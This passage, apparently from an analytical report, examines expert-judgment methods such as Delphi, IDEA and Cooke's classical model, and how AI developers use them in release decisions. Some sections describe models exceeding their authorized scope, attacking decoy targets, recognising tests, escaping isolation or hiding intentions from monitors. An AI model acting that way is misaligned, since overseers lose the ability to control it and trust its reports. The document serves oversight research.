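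Correlated errors can also make a panel look better than it is, because people who make the same mistake agree with each other. At a correlation of 0.5, a noise audit with many assessors would find a variance of about 4 within each case, even though each assessor's error has a variance of 8. Reviewers who trained in the same field, read the same test results and talk every day probably have highly correlated errors. One outsider who ran separate tests could therefore improve the average more than several extra colleagues.

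The company also has to choose a formula for the average. If one reviewer puts a model's risk at 0.1 percent and another at 10 percent, the ordinary average is 5.05 percent. The geometric average, which is the square root of their product, is 1 percent. With a limit of 4.8 percent, the company would hold the model back if it used the ordinary average and release it if it used the geometric average, so it should choose the formula before it sees the estimates.

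Averaging ranges can go wrong too. Suppose one reviewer thinks the risk is between 0 and 2 percent, and another thinks it is between 8 and 10. Averaging the ends gives a range of 4 to 6 percent, which neither reviewer believes. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that in 18 of 33 studies, ranges averaged this way fitted the true answers so badly that chance was an unlikely explanation. Averaging the reviewers' probabilities for each possible value is safer, because it keeps both ranges and gives each half the weight.

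### Delphi

Experts can correct each other's misunderstandings in a meeting, but they may also defer to whoever speaks first. The RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to let experts exchange reasons without that pressure. Its core principles, according to *Scalable Delphi* (2026), are repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. Each expert answers alone, and an organizer sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons without names. The experts then revise their answers, and this repeats until the answers settle or the planned rounds are over.

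In an early Delphi experiment that Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and their final ones from 167 to 360. Nobody knows whether the true number lay within the final range. Delphi improves accuracy only if the people who change their minds are mostly those who were wrong, but people also move toward the majority just because it is the majority.

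On balance, the Delphi method seems to improve accuracy. In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate estimates in twelve studies, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and equally accurate in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent advantage over other structured methods. Many of these studies used students and general-knowledge questions, so they provide weaker evidence about specialists judging a new technology.

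### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts study the question and answer it alone, discuss their answers with a facilitator, and then answer again alone. The organizer combines the second answers with a formula. The discussion lets experts share evidence and check whether they all understand the question in the same way. Unlike many Delphi studies, the protocol does not aim for consensus.

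Each expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes. Suppose a reviewer's best guess for a risk is 4 percent, with a range of 2 to 10 percent and 60 percent confidence. To compare this with other reviewers' answers, the organizer can convert it to an 80 percent range by multiplying the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60, which gives about 1.3 to 12 percent. This range is a convenient approximation, and the reviewer might not agree with it.

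In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried the protocol on a question about AI and cybercrime. They told computer security experts that a criminal group had a 25 percent chance of creating working malware without AI. The experts then saw a hacking puzzle and estimated the group's chance if it had an AI model that could solve this puzzle but none harder. They did this for five puzzles in all, in order of difficulty.

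The experts worked in two groups, with colleagues from the same organization split between them. The table shows their answers for the fourth puzzle, which had taken the fastest human team about four hours.

| Group | First estimates | Average | Estimates after discussion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55%, 40%, 60% | 52% | 60%, 55%, 60% | 58% |
| B | 35%, 32% | 34% | 33%, 33% | 33% |

Discussion narrowed the disagreement within each group but widened the gap between the groups' averages from about 18 to 25 points. Group A concluded that many criminals have limited skills, so an AI model this capable would help them a great deal. Group B concluded that puzzles are neat and isolated while real malware development is messy, so solving puzzles proves little. A company that had convened only one group would have seen close agreement and not known that a similar panel would reach a very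 different answer.

Only seven experts in the pilot answered every question, and Murray and colleagues removed answers from two who had misunderstood what they were estimating. But the pilot shows how discussion can bring experts close to consensus. It also showed that they disagreed about whether puzzles resemble real attacks. A company could investigate that directly by testing whether people do better at realistic hacking tasks with the model than without it.

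### Cooke's classical model

Delphi and IDEA usually give every expert equal weight. In the 1980s the mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed scoring experts on questions with known answers and giving more weight to those who did well. The method, which Cooke calls the classical model, has since been used for many purposes, including assessing volcanic hazards on the Caribbean island of Montserrat.

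The organizer writes a set of *calibration questions* from the experts' own field. The experts must not know the answers, but the organizer must have them or be able to get them soon. For each question, an expert typically gives three numbers, the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. If an expert's percentiles are right, the true value should fall below the lowest number 5 percent of the time, between the lowest and middle numbers 45 percent of the time, and so on. The table compares two imaginary experts on ten questions.

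| Where the true value fell | Expected | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5th percentile | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Between the 5th and 50th | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Between the 50th and 95th | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Above the 95th percentile | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Statistical accuracy | – | 0.83 | 0.002 |
| Information | – | 1 | 2 |
| Combined score | – | 0.83 | 0.004 |

*Statistical accuracy* is the probability of a mismatch at least this large if the expert's percentiles were right. A's mismatch would be ordinary, but B's ranges missed six of the ten true values, which would happen about twice in a thousand times. The *information* score is higher for experts who concentrate their probability in narrower ranges, and B's score is assumed here to be twice A's. The combined score is the product of the two, and weights are proportional to it, so A gets more than 99 percent of the weight. The method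 usually also sets a minimum statistical accuracy, below which an expert gets no weight.

This scoring can matter a great deal because experts differ so much. Colson and Cooke (2018) report in *Expert elicitation* that fewer than a third of individual experts were statistically accurate in the 33 studies from 2006 to early 2015. When the same questions were used to set and test the weights, weighting experts by performance gave a better combined score than weighting them equally in all but one study. That test favors performance weights, just as testing a fitted rule on the cases used to build it makes the rule look good.

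### Do performance weights work on new questions?

A fairer test would use the questions the studies were meant to answer, but organizers rarely learn those answers. Colson and Cooke therefore set the weights using 80 percent of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result this lopsided would occur about one time in a thousand.

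However, the advantage came from narrower ranges. On new questions, the performance-weighted answers had about twice the information score of the equal-weighted ones but only about three quarters of their statistical accuracy. Multiplying these ratios gives 1.5, close to the average improvement of 1.44 that Colson and Cooke report. They consider the loss of accuracy small, since individual experts' scores often differ by factors of thousands. A company worried about rare disasters could reasonably disagree, because a range that is too narrow may leave out the worst outcomes.

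Other researchers have been less convinced that the weights work on new questions. In 2008, Robert Clemen tested this by removing one question at a time, recalculating the weights and applying them to the missing question. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng used the same method and found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but no significant difference when they extended the analysis to 40.

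Cooke replies that removing one question at a time is biased against his method. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80 percent chance of heads and another gives it 20 percent. After five heads and five tails, they deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50 percent. If the tester removes one tail, the expert who favors heads gets four times the other's weight. The combined forecast for heads rises to 68 percent, so the missing tail gets a probability of 32 percent. Removing any toss shifts weight toward the expert who gave its result the lower probability.

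That reply is sound for the coin example, but it doesn't show how much the bias affected the studies that Clemen, Lin and Cheng examined. Colson and Cooke say that Lin and Cheng's figures differ greatly from those of the standard software. Their own test is limited because a study with ten calibration questions leaves only two for testing, although averaging over every split makes the result more stable. Because Cooke originated the method, an independent replication would strengthen the evidence.

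An earlier analysis by Justin Eggstaff and two colleagues instead measured how close the middle estimates were to the truth. Performance weights gave a closer estimate than equal weights in 74 percent of the test predictions, so they seem to improve middle estimates as well as narrow the ranges.

Strong weighting can also undo the benefit of averaging. In 12 of the 33 studies, a common version of the method scored exactly the same as the single best expert, presumably because nobody else received any weight. This works well if the panel contains a good expert. Colson and Cooke found that performance weights improved the combined score on new questions by an average factor of 1.54 when the best expert was statistically accurate, and by 1.14 when even the best expert was not. Success was not clearly related to the number of experts or the number of calibration questions.

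### Structured professional judgment

*Structured professional judgment* guides a single assessor, whereas the methods described so far organize a group of experts. It fixes which factors to consider but leaves the conclusion to the assessor. The best-known example is the HCR-20, which Christopher Webster and colleagues in Canada introduced in 1995 to assess the risk of violence. It has ten factors from the person's history (such as earlier violence), five about their current mental state, and five about how they would manage in future (such as whether they would have support).

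The assessor decides whether each factor is present and how relevant it is to this person, and considers what kind of violence could occur and what might prevent it. The assessor then rates the risk as low, moderate or high, without relying on a total or cut-off. A man with few of the twenty factors who has bought a gun and named his intended victim can therefore get a high rating. This lets the assessor handle broken-leg cases without a formal override.

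The evidence for structuring an assessment is stronger than the evidence for letting the assessor decide the final rating freely. Viljoen and colleagues found that tools' total scores predicted offending better than unstructured judgments. But a total score is a mechanical rule, even when a researcher calculates it from a tool that is meant to leave the final rating to the assessor. The result supports collecting evidence on fixed factors and adding it up, but it does not establish that assessors who look at the same factors and then give a free rating do as well.

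In 2003 Kevin Douglas and two colleagues reported on 100 forensic psychiatric patients whom assessors had rated using the HCR-20. The final ratings predicted later violence and improved on predictions from the numerical scores alone. A larger review that Palo Alto University describes found no significant difference in predictive accuracy between structured professional judgment tools and fitted ones. This does not prove that the two are equally good, and the probation officers' poor record with overrides is a reason for caution.

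Even good tools make many errors. In the review that Palo Alto University describes, 41 percent of people classed as high risk went on to commit violence, while 91 percent of those classed as low risk did not. Such tools are much better at identifying people who are probably safe than people who are dangerous. The percentages also depend on how common violence is in the group. If an equally skilled tool looked for a much rarer outcome, an even larger share of its alarms would be false.

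### Rating each danger before reaching a conclusion

In the 1950s, after finding that the Israeli army's assessments predicted little, Kahneman designed a new interview for recruits. The interviewers had to ask factual questions about six traits, scoring each trait before going on to the next. A formula would combine the scores. The interviewers complained that he was turning them into robots, so he let them close their eyes at the end, imagine the recruit as a soldier, and give an overall score.

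The sum of the six scores predicted performance much better than the old interviews had. To Kahneman's surprise, the interviewers' closing intuition did as well as the sum. Delaying the overall impression apparently made it more useful, because the interviewers had already collected the evidence in an orderly way. An early impression can affect how people see everything else, which psychologists call the *halo effect*. An interviewer who likes a recruit's confidence may also rate him as more punctual.

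Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony turned this idea into the *mediating assessments protocol* in 2019, for decisions such as whether to buy a company. Before looking at the evidence, the decision-makers list the aspects that should determine the decision. Different analysts then assess each aspect separately where possible, comparing it with similar cases. The decision-makers discuss and score the aspects one by one before they discuss the decision as a whole. They can use intuition at this last stage, but with all the scores in front of them.

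A company could have one team assess an AI model's ability to help make weapons, another assess its hacking ability, and a third try to break its safeguards. If each team worked without seeing the others' conclusions, one reassuring result would be less likely to influence the rest. The company would also find out whether the teams agreed because they had separate evidence or because they had all relied on the same test.

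There is much less evidence for the protocol as a whole than for its individual parts. The army interview and later research on structured hiring interviews support scoring traits separately, but hiring involves many similar candidates, unlike a decision to buy a company or release a model. Averaging the scores can also hide a serious danger. If a model scores 9 out of 10 for hacking danger and 2, 2, 3 and 2 for four other dangers, its average is only 3.6. A soldier's strengths may make up for a weakness in one trait, but a low risk of biological attacks does nothing to prevent a cyberattack. The company should therefore compare each danger with its own limit, as well as look at the total.

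### Forecasts of biological risk

Several groups have recently used structured methods to estimate risks from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) summarizes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The participants estimated the chance that people would deliberately or accidentally cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again, assuming that AI had reached certain levels of ability.

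| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with strong safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

Conditional questions like these are useful because they separate the chance that AI gains an ability from the harm that would follow. The answers also suggest which protections matter. By the experts' estimates, the safeguards and screening would remove about nine tenths of the added risk. But these estimates are medians of opinions about events that may never happen, so their precision is not evidence that they are accurate.

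The first assumption soon came true. Most participants had expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the Institute and the nonprofit SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The earlier conditional estimates implied that forecasts for 2028 should then rise to about 1.5 percent. Yet the median in a later survey by the Institute was still 0.3 percent, even though the question also counted outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. The later survey had different participants, and some may not have known about the test result or may have doubted its importance. Still, a company should not assume that experts will raise their estimates when a warning sign they have named appears.

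The later survey also comes closest to testing such a panel against real outcomes. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of a randomized trial by the nonprofit Active Site. In the trial, 153 novices spent eight weeks trying to complete laboratory tasks related to building a virus. One group could use the internet, while the other could also use AI models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed.

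| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster's prediction | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist's prediction | 30% | 40% |
| Median prediction of all participants | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The differences between the groups are uncertain because there were only 17 virologists and one trial to predict. But the overall error was large, and most people erred in the same direction, so averaging their forecasts could not have removed it.

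People in the earlier survey underestimated how soon AI would do well on a virology test, while people in the later one overestimated how much AI would help novices in a laboratory. A company therefore has to know which part of the risk its reviewers tend to misjudge, and can't correct their estimates by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

### Expert estimates of cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) went beyond the small malware pilot and estimated whole chains of events in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a paper from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on managing AI risks. They calculated the yearly damage from a type of attack by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success.

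Breaking a risk into parts makes it easier to see where experts disagree, but it can multiply their errors if those errors are in the same direction. For example, 100 groups each making ten attempts a year, with a 5 percent chance of success and $200,000 of damage per success, would cause $10 million of damage a year. If an expert overestimates all four numbers by a factor of two, the result is 16 times too high. Murray and colleagues therefore took all the numbers for each simulated outcome from a single expert, which preserved any tendency of that expert to guess high or low throughout.

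Of the 43 experts approached, nine took part in two rounds of estimates on one ransomware scenario, with a discussion led by superforecasters in between. The scenario could require up to 50 estimates from each expert. One expert, probably overlooking the baseline, predicted that AI would reduce a quantity to a third of its baseline value. Another gave the same answer regardless of how capable the AI was assumed to be. These mistakes would be hard to find in an overall opinion, but written estimates give someone a chance to ask about them.

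The researchers had no outcomes to test the experts against, so they checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when their answers were further from the group's. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. This suggests that some experts allow for the possibility that they are wrong when they disagree with the group, and others hardly do. The correlations can't show who was right, because the whole group may have been mistaken.

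To cover more scenarios, Murray and colleagues also had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five imaginary experts with different backgrounds. Its probability estimates were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but its quantity estimates were up to 70 percent lower. The simulated experts also disagreed less than the human ones, which may be falsely reassuring because five versions of one model probably share most of their errors. If assessors' errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging five estimates reduces the error variance by only 8 percent compared with using one.

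Murray and colleagues recommend against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, reach a similar view of the whole field after a workshop with 22 experts. They note that nuclear engineers can usually list the ways a plant might fail, but a general-purpose AI system has far too many uses for anyone to do the same. The EU's code of practice requires developers to use "state of the art" risk modeling, but Jackson and colleagues find no agreement on what that is.

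### Calibration questions for a release panel

None of these AI studies weighted experts by their performance as Cooke's model does, but Parry and colleagues came close. They scored participants on twelve questions with known answers and looked separately at the best 15, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. This group's median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.18 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for all participants. The middle half of the group's estimates still ranged from 0.01 to 0.725 percent, so most of the disagreement remained even among the best performers.

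A panel that reviews AI models could answer its own calibration questions before each release. Good questions are about the same model, require the same kinds of judgment as the release decision, and have answers that will soon be known.

| Question for each reviewer | When the answer comes | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| What share of a set of unused test attacks will get past the safeguards? | Within days | Judgment of known weaknesses |
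| How many hours will a new outside team need to get past them? | Within weeks | Judgment of unknown weaknesses |
| How much will the model's score rise if testers allow it ten attempts instead of one? | Within days | Judgment of hidden ability |
| How much better will novices do at a harmless laboratory task with the model's help? | Within months | Judgment of practical effects |
| How many accounts will the company close for attempted misuse in the first 90 days? | After three months | Judgment of how people will use the model |

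Reviewers would give three percentiles for each quantity. Someone outside the panel should choose the questions, because a reviewer who has seen early test results could score well without having better judgment. Two or three questions of each type would be enough for a first set of scores. After four releases, each reviewer would have answered forty or more questions, far more than the handful of release decisions they had made. The question about closed accounts needs care, because the number closed depends on how hard the company looks for misuse as well as on how much misuse there is.

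A reviewer's score should affect their weight only on the kind of question tested. Someone who predicts safeguard failures well deserves more weight on safeguards, but not necessarily on whether criminals would want to use the model. Estimates of the chance of a catastrophe can't be scored in the same way, because a run of releases without one hardly distinguishes a good estimate from a bad one. Until someone finds suitable test questions about rare events, a company has little basis for weighting reviewers unequally on that part of the estimate. It can still collect the reviewers' answers separately, average them with a formula chosen beforehand, and show the full range to whoever decides on the release.

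## How AI developers decide on release

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's safety policy, decide together whether to release a model. Staff experts first draft a *risk report* on what the company's models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe, and how well the protections work. Colleagues then criticize the draft. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also requires the report to explain whether the models' benefits justify their risks, so the same document contains both the prediction and the value judgment.

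The policy requires outside review only for "highly capable" models, such as those that could replace Anthropic's researchers. At least one reviewer must be an expert with no stake in the result. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the company's directors and has no financial interest in it, can also ask for an outside review. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the power to approve the reviewers, which makes it harder for the company to pick people likely to agree with it.

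OpenAI's staff write one report on a model's abilities and another on its safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group reads both, assesses the remaining risk, and advises the company's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to release. The group consists of OpenAI leaders from different departments. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the leadership accept or reject the advice, with oversight from a board committee. The committee can delay a release until the company resolves any safety concerns, according to OpenAI's (2025) update for the Paris AI summit.

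OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a longer process. A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from isolated research systems to use by employees, and another before it reaches the public. The Safety Advisory Group may not see every case, since OpenAI writes only that determinations "may be reviewed" with it. The group also depends on the staff who supply its evidence. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI broke up the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

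Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds to warn it when a model may be close to a critical capability level. When a model reaches an alert threshold, bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve the response, according to a provision quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*. The company's 2025 framework also requires such a body to approve the safety case before the general release of a model that has reached a critical level.

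At all three companies, people use holistic judgment at least twice. Experts first combine test results into a view of the risk, and senior managers then combine that view with everything else they know.

### Claude Opus 4.6

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its policy had a threshold for AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic had automated tests for this ability, but the model did so well on most of them that they could no longer show it was below the threshold. The company therefore surveyed 16 of its staff, according to the model's system card, the document of test results that accompanies a release. None of them thought better software around the model could make it a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

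Anthropic called this kind of assessment more subjective than it would like. The same staff estimated that the model had raised their productivity by anywhere from 30 to 700 percent, which shows that people can agree on which side of a threshold a model falls while reporting very different experiences of it. These estimates can't serve as a noise audit, because people with different jobs may really have gained different amounts. Anthropic could at least check the three-month prediction in May.

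In addition to the survey, Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of sabotage for Opus 4.6, although it had decided that the model was below the threshold. When it released the previous model, it had promised such a report for every later model that was clearly more capable. Whether to write the report therefore depended on comparing two models, which people usually find easier than judging whether one model has reached an absolute level.

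### Claude Opus 5.5 and the August risk report

By the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it was publishing risk reports that covered its models together and could add updates on individual models between reports. Anyone reviewing a new model therefore has to judge how much of the latest full report's argument still applies to it.

The August 2026 report shows how long such an argument can be. Its first part deals with misalignment, which means that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic makes eight main claims there, one of which is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behavior in general, and unknown to the company, is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support this claim:

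| Line of evidence | How unlikely it makes the problem |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experience with training designed to be adversarial | Somewhat unlikely |
| The way Anthropic trained the models in question | Somewhat unlikely |
| Tests of the models' alignment | Unlikely |

None of the four pieces of evidence is strong enough to support the conclusion alone, so the conclusion depends on how independent they are. Suppose the first leaves a 20 percent chance of a hidden problem (odds of 1 to 4), and each of the other three is three times as likely to look reassuring if there is no problem as if there is one. If those three are independent, the odds of a problem fall to 1 to 108, or about 0.9 percent. If all three would miss the same problems, they count as only one piece of evidence, and the odds fall to 1 to 12, or about 7.7 percent.

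People can disagree this much without noticing when they describe risks in words. In 1951 US intelligence analysts agreed to describe an attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. Reviewers who all approve the phrase "very unlikely" may also differ by a factor of ten unless they have agreed on what probability it means.

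The August report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. An AI model may well find gaps that people have missed. But Claude's approval is weak independent evidence, because if a Claude model had the hidden fault in question, the fault could affect its review. Anthropic lists the related limitation that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

### GPT-6 Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in GPT-6 Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on early test results and expert assessments. It then paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, so doubt alone was enough to trigger the precautions.

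Twenty-five days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model met the definition. Astra had scored 100 percent on a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that the software's makers did not know about. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

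A model can meet the Critical definition by attacking "many" such systems without human help, so experts still had to judge how far these results would carry over to other systems. That judgment was fairly easy, because the tests covered the ability directly and the model passed them. Judging whether the safeguards were good enough was harder. OpenAI concluded that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already criticized the framework for not making clear what level of assurance would meet this standard.

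OpenAI published two kinds of measurement in support. When testers tried to trick the models into helping with forbidden hacking tasks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. If each attempt on Astra had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who tried 20 times would have an 83 percent chance of getting help at least once. Whether an attack succeeds also depends on OpenAI's other safeguards, which screen requests and restrict access to the most advanced hacking abilities. The refusal rate doesn't measure whether those safeguards are strong enough.

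For the other measurement, OpenAI placed fake targets near very hard or impossible hacking tasks to see whether a model would attack them instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. By the rule of three, no attempts in 100 such tests would still be compatible with a true rate of 3 percent. OpenAI also modeled these tests on the Hugging Face incident and gave special attention to respect for security restrictions when it trained Astra. The result is therefore good evidence that OpenAI reduced a fault it knew about, but weaker evidence about how Astra would respond to an unfamiliar opportunity to break security restrictions.

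### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but held it back. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI had cited good results on staying within scope as a reason to release GPT-6 Astra, so its alignment test results can evidently count against a release as well as for one.

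OpenAI says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. This published reason is general, and someone still has to decide how reliable a model must be before release. A model that exceeds its authority in one task out of 10,000 may seem dependable to an employee who gives it ten tasks a day, but it would do so 100 times a day if the public gave it a million tasks.

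OpenAI will not see how this version would have behaved in public use, but it can keep testing the model in isolation and record whether further violations appear, which would show at least in part whether its reviewers judged the model correctly.

### Safety cases and the Nimrod disaster

OpenAI wants to base more release decisions on safety cases. Safety-critical industries have long used them, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) discusses AI developers' use of safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

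The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines that OpenAI published on September 29, 2026. They cover only reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, not the release of a finished model. Their three parts can still show how a safety case works. The main claim of the case might be that a training run will not cause serious harm outside the company, and each part would support that claim.

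| Supporting claim | Evidence that the guidelines would provide | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Training does not reward misconduct | Checks of the training data, and penalties for models that exploit flaws in a test | The model behaves well only when it recognizes a test |
| A model that misbehaves cannot get out | Repeated attacks on the isolated systems, using models from the training run | It finds a route that nobody tried |
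| Monitors would catch it in time | Live alerts that pause the run, and records that nobody can alter | It stops revealing its intentions in its written reasoning |

An advantage of a safety case over an overall opinion is that a critic can challenge one claim and see what else depends on it. Deciding whether the claims together are strong enough still takes holistic judgment, because no formula can settle it. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

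Even aviation has produced very bad safety cases. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refueling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. The aircraft's safety case, which the manufacturer BAE Systems had largely drawn up over the previous few years, rated the danger of fire in that part of the aircraft as improbable.

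The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry behind *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. When BAE Systems handed over its work on the safety case, it had left about 40 percent of the hazards open and 30 percent unclassified. Haddon-Cave suggested renaming the safety case a "risk case" so that authors would look for dangers rather than proof of safety.

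An AI company could make the same mistake if it took a series of releases without a catastrophe as proof that its models were safe. Employees who write a safety case usually know which conclusion the company wants, and often when it hopes to launch. The company could ask a second team to write the strongest case against release from the same evidence. That team would also start from a fixed conclusion, but the people deciding could compare the two documents and see which claims still seemed sound.

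### What outside reviewers found

METR found Anthropic's argument about automated research in the February 2026 risk report inadequate, but later agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk. According to thezvi's summary of a METR review in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk is low.

A reviewer with other evidence can reasonably accept a conclusion and reject the argument for it, so agreement about the risk does not prove that the safety case is sound. METR, for example, had measured the pace of Anthropic's research itself. A weak safety case also does not prove that a model is dangerous. If METR's staff read Anthropic's reasoning before forming a view, their agreement is less independent than a separate estimate would be. An outside reviewer could avoid this by estimating the risk from the raw results before reading the company's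 argument.

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups that will work partly inside the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes what each group will do.

| Group | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
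| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's work comes closest to testing a safety case. A team of six will spend four months examining four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers and that models have not tried to subvert them during internal use. Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a second in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions. Outsiders can otherwise only infer this from published documents.

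OpenAI describes the groups' access as "deep" in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and it includes source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. But the groups cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to. Mowshowitz also points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Three former OpenAI safety researchers argue that these conditions make it easy for the company to hide whatever it wants.

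The publication terms could bias the results too. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm unwelcome facts more often than welcome ones, the published evidence will look too favorable, as the published drug trials did. Apollo can at least tell readers when OpenAI has refused and how the missing information limits its conclusions.

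### Proposals for shared checks

OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed that developers share more of this work with outside bodies. *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* (thezvi) describes a plan in which a US government center would have to evaluate the most capable models and recommend protections, but could not approve or block a release. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on November 30, 2026. He called for mandatory risk assessments before training or internal use, independent testing, and regulators with the power to block releases. A center that can only advise could be as accurate as one that can block releases, if it sees the same evidence.

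On the same day, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on a series of limits and show that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each one. The first limit would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behavior, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI suggested tracking progress toward the limits partly with *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

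Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. It is one divided by the geometric average of the probabilities that the model gave to the pieces of text that came next. If those probabilities were 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their geometric average is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. The calculation is mechanical, but companies divide text into pieces differently. If two companies' models each give a passage a probability of 1 in 4,096, they predicted it equally well. But if one company divides the passage into six pieces and the other into twelve, the first model has a perplexity of 4 and the second has a perplexity of 2.

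OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from the company's internal code. Testing every model on the same text, divided the same way, would solve part of these problems. Like the EU's computing threshold, perplexity would still be easy to calculate but only loosely related to danger.

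### How the procedures compare with the research

Research on judgment supports some practices that a company can adopt without data on catastrophes. The table compares these practices with what the three developers have disclosed about their procedures.

| Practice | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers give independent first estimates | A staff survey for Opus 4.6, but no general requirement is apparent | Not apparent | Not apparent |
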